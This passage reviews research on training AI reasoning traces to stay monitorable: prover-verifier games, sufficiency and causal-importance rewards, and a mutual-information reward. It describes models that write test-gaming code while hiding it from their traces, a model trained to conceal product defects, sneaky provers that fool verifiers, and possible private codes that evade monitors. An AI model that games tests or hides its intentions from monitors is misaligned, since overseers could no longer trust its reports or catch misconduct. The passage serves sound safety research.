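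A reasoning trace can also stop being informative even when it isn't rewarded directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Redwood warns developers not to focus so much on accidental grading of the trace that they neglect habits copied from older models and spillover from rewards on answers.

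One compromise is to reward only narrow properties that a program can check without interpreting the text. DeepSeek's language reward gives "I will change the test" the same score as any other English sentence, so the model loses no reward by admitting to cheating. A length penalty can discourage such admissions, because they take up tokens and the model may not need them to reach the answer. Of the rewards for readability, a language reward therefore seems the least likely to hide misconduct, although this judgement is based on how the reward works, not on a test with a model that cheats. Baker and colleagues suggest another compromise, supervising only part of the trace.

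Anwar and colleagues propose deliberately training models to be monitorable. Their reward for informative traces doesn't require a monitor's verdict or labels for good and bad behaviour. A trace that openly admits cheating helps to predict the cheating that follows, so this reward should favour such traces.

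## Is it better to reward reasoning for being useful than for looking good?

Rewarding reasoning for being useful is more promising than rewarding it for looking good, but it matters who finds it useful. The reward can depend on whether a weaker model can check the solution, whether another model can recover the answer from the trace, or whether the trace predicts what the model does next. Such rewards have improved reasoning in several experiments, usually without lowering accuracy. But most of the experiments used small models, and none compared this kind of reward with an LLM judge of clarity.

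### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct.

The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect ones that do. Each round, the researchers train a new verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones using examples from earlier rounds, then train a new prover against it. Tricks that worked in one round become training data for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

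The reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average score for the same problem and role. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 2 points above the average and for one that scores at or below the average.

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
| Correct or wrong, at or below average | −1 | −1 |

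Even in the helpful role, a correct solution loses reward if it fails to convince the verifier. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but with that reward the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over time. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly reached the last step, 5 × 9, but gave the result as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the rest correctly and got 75.

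The researchers tested whether people benefited too by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They first tested a prover rewarded only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

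The game prevented this decline. By the end, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as they could check the starting model's. The prover had also become much better at maths, but its accuracy had improved only about half as much as with the correctness reward. Researchers call this smaller gain in accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with the correctness reward.

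One experiment comes close to rewarding solutions for looking good. Its prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly. This was a pilot study with design flaws, so it is only weak evidence that the reward for correctness made the difference.

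The game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

The game doesn't test faithfulness. A prover could find the answer by one method, write up another, and earn the same reward. Kirchner and colleagues make this distinction and suggest that one model could solve the problem while a second turns its reasoning into a solution people can check.

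Kim and Lee tested this idea with much smaller models. They trained a solver solely to answer correctly, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier without changing the answer. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost reward if its rewrite was unusually convincing. The solver answered 57.0% of test questions correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game.

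The tax disappeared, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The prover in the ordinary game had to write its final solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another major reason for its low accuracy. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call the translator "faithful" when its answer matches the solver's, so a "faithful" translation can still misrepresent how the solver reached its answer. This approach produces an explanation and leaves the trace alone, which is what many safety researchers want.

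### Rewarding sufficiency and causal importance

Yu and colleagues rewarded the trace directly, using their measures of sufficiency (whether the trace is enough to work out the answer without the question) and causal importance (how much the answer depends on the trace). They added one measure at a time to the outcome reward:

*R* = *R*_outcome + *w* × sufficiency, or *R* = *R*_outcome + *w* × causal importance

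A weight of 1 worked best for both rewards. Each reward generally improved the other measure too, and final accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on outcomes alone. Causal importance rose even when the reward was for sufficiency. Because causal importance doesn't use GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the sufficiency score, this rise makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to exploit that verifier.

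Another model also rated the traces as more concrete, with more intermediate steps and explicit calculations, though their vocabulary was less varied than after fine-tuning on expert traces. Unlike that fine-tuning, these rewards need no expert traces, but they also give the model no new information about the task. So they didn't reliably raise accuracy where the starting model got almost nothing right.

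A model could earn the sufficiency reward by just repeating the question. Suppose the question asks it to reverse the list 4, 7, 9. The trace "I need to reverse 4, 7, 9" contains no work, but a capable verifier can get 9, 7, 4 from it without seeing the question.

To check for this, Yu and colleagues used a stricter measure that removes any paraphrase of the question from the trace before the verifier processes it. Models trained on the ordinary sufficiency reward still improved on this measure, so they had not merely learned to repeat the question.

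The model gets the sufficiency reward even when its answer is wrong. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace gets the same reward as a correct answer with a vague one. A sufficient trace could help a reader find the mistake, but rewarding it regardless of the answer weakens the incentive to be right. Accuracy held up anyway. Three further runs with the causal-importance reward ended with about the same accuracy as the baseline, although the baseline learned faster at first. The cost of calling the verifier prevented similar repeats with the sufficiency reward.

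### Reasoning that works as an example

A good solution to one problem can help a model solve another. Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, call this property demonstration utility. To measure it, they show the model a question and a candidate trace, followed by a second question. They then calculate how much more likely the model becomes to write a known good solution to the second question:

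gain = average of [log *p*(good solution, with the trace shown first) − log *p*(good solution alone)]

Across thousands of correct solutions from models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the measure's correlation with another language model's quality ratings was 0.41 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger. Trace length, the model's own confidence and agreement with the most common answer had correlations no stronger than 0.18 with those ratings.

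Calculating this gain for every rollout would be far too slow, since scoring about 12,000 solutions against 100 examples took roughly 80 hours. Mei and colleagues instead put a good worked example before each training question, let the model answer, and reward only correct answers. They show that this has nearly the same effect as giving more weight to traces that would themselves make good examples.

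The argument uses Bayes' rule. If a trace makes the example's solution more likely, then showing the example should make the trace more likely by the same factor. Suppose two correct traces each have a probability of 0.10 when the model sees only the question. Trace A would make the example's solution 1.5 times as likely, and trace B would make it half as likely. With the example shown first, the probability of A becomes 0.15 and that of B becomes 0.05. The model now writes A three times as often as B, so training reinforces A more, although both earn the same reward for a correct answer. (The argument assumes that the model treats two problems consistently whichever comes first, which is only roughly true of real language models.)

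The method added less than 5% to training time. Compared with DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, it raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 53.9% to 56.4% for the smaller model and from 65.3% to 67.8% for the larger one. Neither model was shown examples during testing. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, and the rated quality of the reasoning also improved.

The experiments covered only maths, and the worked examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Useful examples also may not be readable. In the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues, most models learned best from the traces that people found hardest to follow. A reward for teaching other models, or the same model, could favour text that works better for models than for people.

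### Traces that predict what the model does

A monitor is meant to predict the model's behaviour, but it often isn't possible to know in advance which behaviour will matter. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward a trace for making the whole output more predictable. Their reward estimates mutual information, which here means how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals.

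For each output in a GRPO group, the method calculates its probability after its own trace and its average probability after all the group's traces:

*R* = (1 / number of output tokens) × ln(probability after its own trace / average probability after the group's traces)

Suppose a model writes two programs for the same prompt, each with a reasoning trace. In trace A, the model says the program will return fixed answers for the visible tests, and it does. In trace B, the model describes a general formula, and the program uses it. To keep the numbers simple, the example treats each program as one token.

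| | Program A (fixed answers) | Program B (general formula) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after trace A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability after trace B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reward | ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 | ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 |

Both traces earn a positive reward because each helps predict the program that follows it. If both had contained the same vague sentence, each program would have been equally likely after either trace, and both rewards would have been 0. If the model had written program A after trace B, the reward would have been ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92. The reward therefore discourages the model from describing a formula and then writing a program that cheats.

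Nothing in the formula rewards honesty or correctness. If every rollout in a group cheats in the same way and every trace describes the cheating, the traces are interchangeable and the reward is about 0. Such a trace earns reward only if some other rollouts behave differently.

Anwar and colleagues add two features. The first directs training toward the least informative traces by capping rewards at the group's 75th percentile. If the cap is 0.6, a trace that scored 0.9 counts as 0.6, so the model gains nothing by improving traces that are already informative.

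The second feature limits how much training can change what follows a given trace. Without this limit, the model could develop a private code. For example, it might learn to begin with "Let me consider this carefully" whenever it is about to cheat, so the model could predict the cheating from the trace but no one else could.

The limit compares the trained model's output probabilities after a given trace with those of the starting model. The measure is the chi-squared divergence:

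divergence = sum over outputs of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

Suppose there are two possible outputs, one of which is cheating, and the opening phrase used to lead to each half the time. If it now leads to cheating 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.4² / 0.5 + 0.4² / 0.5 = 0.64. That exceeds the limit of 0.4 used in the coding experiment, so training pushes it back down. The model can still write different traces, as long as each trace leads to roughly what it would have led to before.

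### Repairing a model that hides its cheating

The coding experiment began with a model that had learned to write code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to keep this out of its traces. Anwar and colleagues trained it with the mutual-information reward and a small format reward, but no reward for correct code and no feedback from a monitor. A separate, fixed monitor then read only the traces the model wrote when programming solutions to 192 new problems. The full method's figures are averages over five runs.

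| Training | Cheating | Truly correct code | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model that hides its cheating) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the cap on informative traces | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Without the divergence limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The full method made the model cheat less and the remaining cheating easier to catch. The number of programs that cheated undetected fell from about 850 to about 170 in every 1,000. False alarms barely increased, so the monitor wasn't catching cheating simply by flagging everything.

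Without the divergence limit, the monitor caught a larger share of the cheating, but it wrongly flagged a fifth of the other programs, and far less of the code was correct. The full method was also sensitive to the limit. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 increased false alarms to 14.9% and reduced correct code to 30.4%, with large differences between runs. The researchers chose 0.4 using training data before they tested on the new problems, so they did not pick the main result as the best of several test scores. But a developer without a way to detect cheating would find it hard to choose the limit.

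The model wrote more correct code after training, even though it wasn't rewarded for correct code. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues swapped traces between the original and trained models. The original model wrote correct code for 12.0% of problems when given its own traces and 47.6% when given the trained model's. The trained model did so for 48.2% with its own traces and 10.8% with the original's. Nearly all the improvement therefore came through the traces. The original model could already write correct code when given a trace that led to it, and training made such traces more common.

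The trained model's cheating was far easier to catch than the original model's, both when the researchers looked only at problems on which both models cheated and when they looked only at the kind of cheating the original model had used. They made these comparisons to check whether the monitor had caught more cheating only because the trained model had stopped cheating in the ways that were hardest to spot.

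The method also worked on the customer-support model, which had learned from reading invented documents about monitoring to hide product defects. The share of defects that the model denied fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

After compression, the results were more modest. On graduate-level science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost legibility and coverage score while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24%. A length bonus was competitive with the method in these tests. The restored steps sometimes affected the answer too. In one AIME problem about counting roots, the compressed trace included an endpoint that the question had excluded, which led to an answer of 150. The retrained model's longer trace accounted for the exclusion and reached the correct answer, 149.

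### Mixed evidence on causal influence

A trace can predict an output without having helped to produce it. To test for influence, Anwar and colleagues used Yu and colleagues' causal importance measure. They calculated it with natural logarithms, so its maximum is about 0.69. Causal importance rose from 0.022 to 0.135 in the coding experiment and from 0.034 to 0.094 in customer support. In coding, the share of traces that matched the resulting program rose from 6.8% to 78.6%. Together with the trace-swapping test, these results are good evidence that the coding model came to rely on its traces.

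On three sets of harmful requests, the monitor became better at predicting whether the response would be safe, but causal importance did not improve. The monitor improved partly because partial traces became less misleading. Before training, 69% of the partial traces that preceded safe answers on HarmBench stated a plan to comply with the harmful request, compared with 24% afterwards. A more accurate statement of the plan helps a monitor even if the model has already made its decision, so it doesn't show that the trace led to the decision.

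The method also seemed to increase the share of traces with at least one step that shifted the answer. That share rose from 24% to 32% when GPT-OSS-20B judged accounts of people's behaviour from prompts containing a misleading cue. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, the traces became about twice as long, and influential steps made up a smaller part of them. This evidence is too weak to show that the model relied more on its reasoning.

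### Could a trace just copy the answer?

The easiest way to make an output predictable is to copy it into the trace. In coding, 35% of the trained model's traces contained copied parts of the final program. As with the length bonus, a monitor could then catch cheating just by reading the code.

Copying explains only part of the improvement. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied text, the monitor still caught 35.6% of the cheating, down from 37.4%. In traces that never contained copied text, it caught 27.3%.

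They also tested how strongly the reward encourages copying, using 50 science questions and a model already trained with that reward. The scores are in thousandths of a unit per output token.

| Trace | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 100.1 |
| Final answer only | 102.7 |
| Original reasoning, then the answer | 105.1 |
| Unrelated reasoning, then the answer | −105.9 |

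Replacing the reasoning with the answer barely raises the score, and filling the trace with irrelevant text before the answer lowers it a lot. Adding the answer to the original reasoning gives the highest score, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

### Private codes and extra computation

The divergence limit discourages a new private code but doesn't rule one out. The trace-swapping test is reassuring because the two models wrote correct code about equally often after the trained model's traces. But the test would miss a code that didn't affect whether the program was correct. The limit also discourages changes to any code the starting model already had, because it compares the trained model with that starting version.

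A trace may also be useful only because writing it gives the model more time to compute. Causal importance can't rule this out. If a model needed 200 filler words to work out a sum, cutting them short would change its answer, so the filler would earn a high reward. The scrambled text in Puduppully and colleagues' experiment might score well for the same reason. Sufficiency gives some protection, because a verifier can't recover a calculation from filler.

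Mutual information also protects against this, because it compares traces within a group. If two traces contain interchangeable filler, the output is about equally likely after either, and neither earns a reward. On the harmful requests, the method made the responses easier to predict while making the traces somewhat shorter, so extra text can't explain the increase in predictability.

The comparison requires 8 × 8 = 64 probability calculations for a group of 8 rollouts and 1,024 for a group of 32. The model doesn't have to generate more text, but Anwar and colleagues expect the method to require a lot of compute for agents that take many steps.

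### Models that don't need a trace

These rewards give little guidance when a model can answer without written reasoning. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.95 whatever its trace contains. Every trace then earns a mutual-information reward of ln(0.95 / 0.95) = 0, whether it contains a sound calculation or irrelevant text. Causal importance is also zero, because cutting the trace changes nothing. Rewarding causal importance could push the model to delay its decision until it has written something, but the model would still be able to decide without writing.

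A sufficiency reward can still favor a clear derivation in this case, but the derivation would explain an answer the model already had. All of these rewards can therefore do less for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve fairly hard problems without a reasoning trace.

Anwar and colleagues recognize the problem and say that further work must establish whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts to evade a monitor. In one encouraging test, their method didn't make a compressed model meaningfully better at controlling what it wrote in its trace, after they adjusted for length.

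### Useful to which reader?

A trace can contain the right information in a form that people can't read. Whether a reward discourages this depends on which model has to use the trace.

| Reward | Model that has to use the text | Can text that only the trained model understands score well? |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | A smaller verifier | No |
| Sufficiency | A separate, capable verifier | No |
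| Causal importance | The model itself | Yes |
| Demonstration utility | The model itself, on another problem | Yes |
| Mutual information | The model itself | Yes, if the starting model already understood it |

With mutual information, the model that writes the trace also calculates how well the trace predicts the output. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets missing information, and that legibility and the monitor's own mistakes need separate work. Their traces remained readable, and three language models from different companies all gave higher combined scores for legibility and coverage after the method repaired a compressed model. But that model already wrote in ordinary English, and the method gave it little incentive to change.

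A developer could add a sufficiency reward to the mutual-information reward, so that a trace would have to both predict the model's behaviour and make sense to another reader. The choice of reader would still matter, because a capable verifier might fill in gaps that a person couldn't, and the prover-verifier experiments suggest that a reader can also be too weak to teach the model anything.
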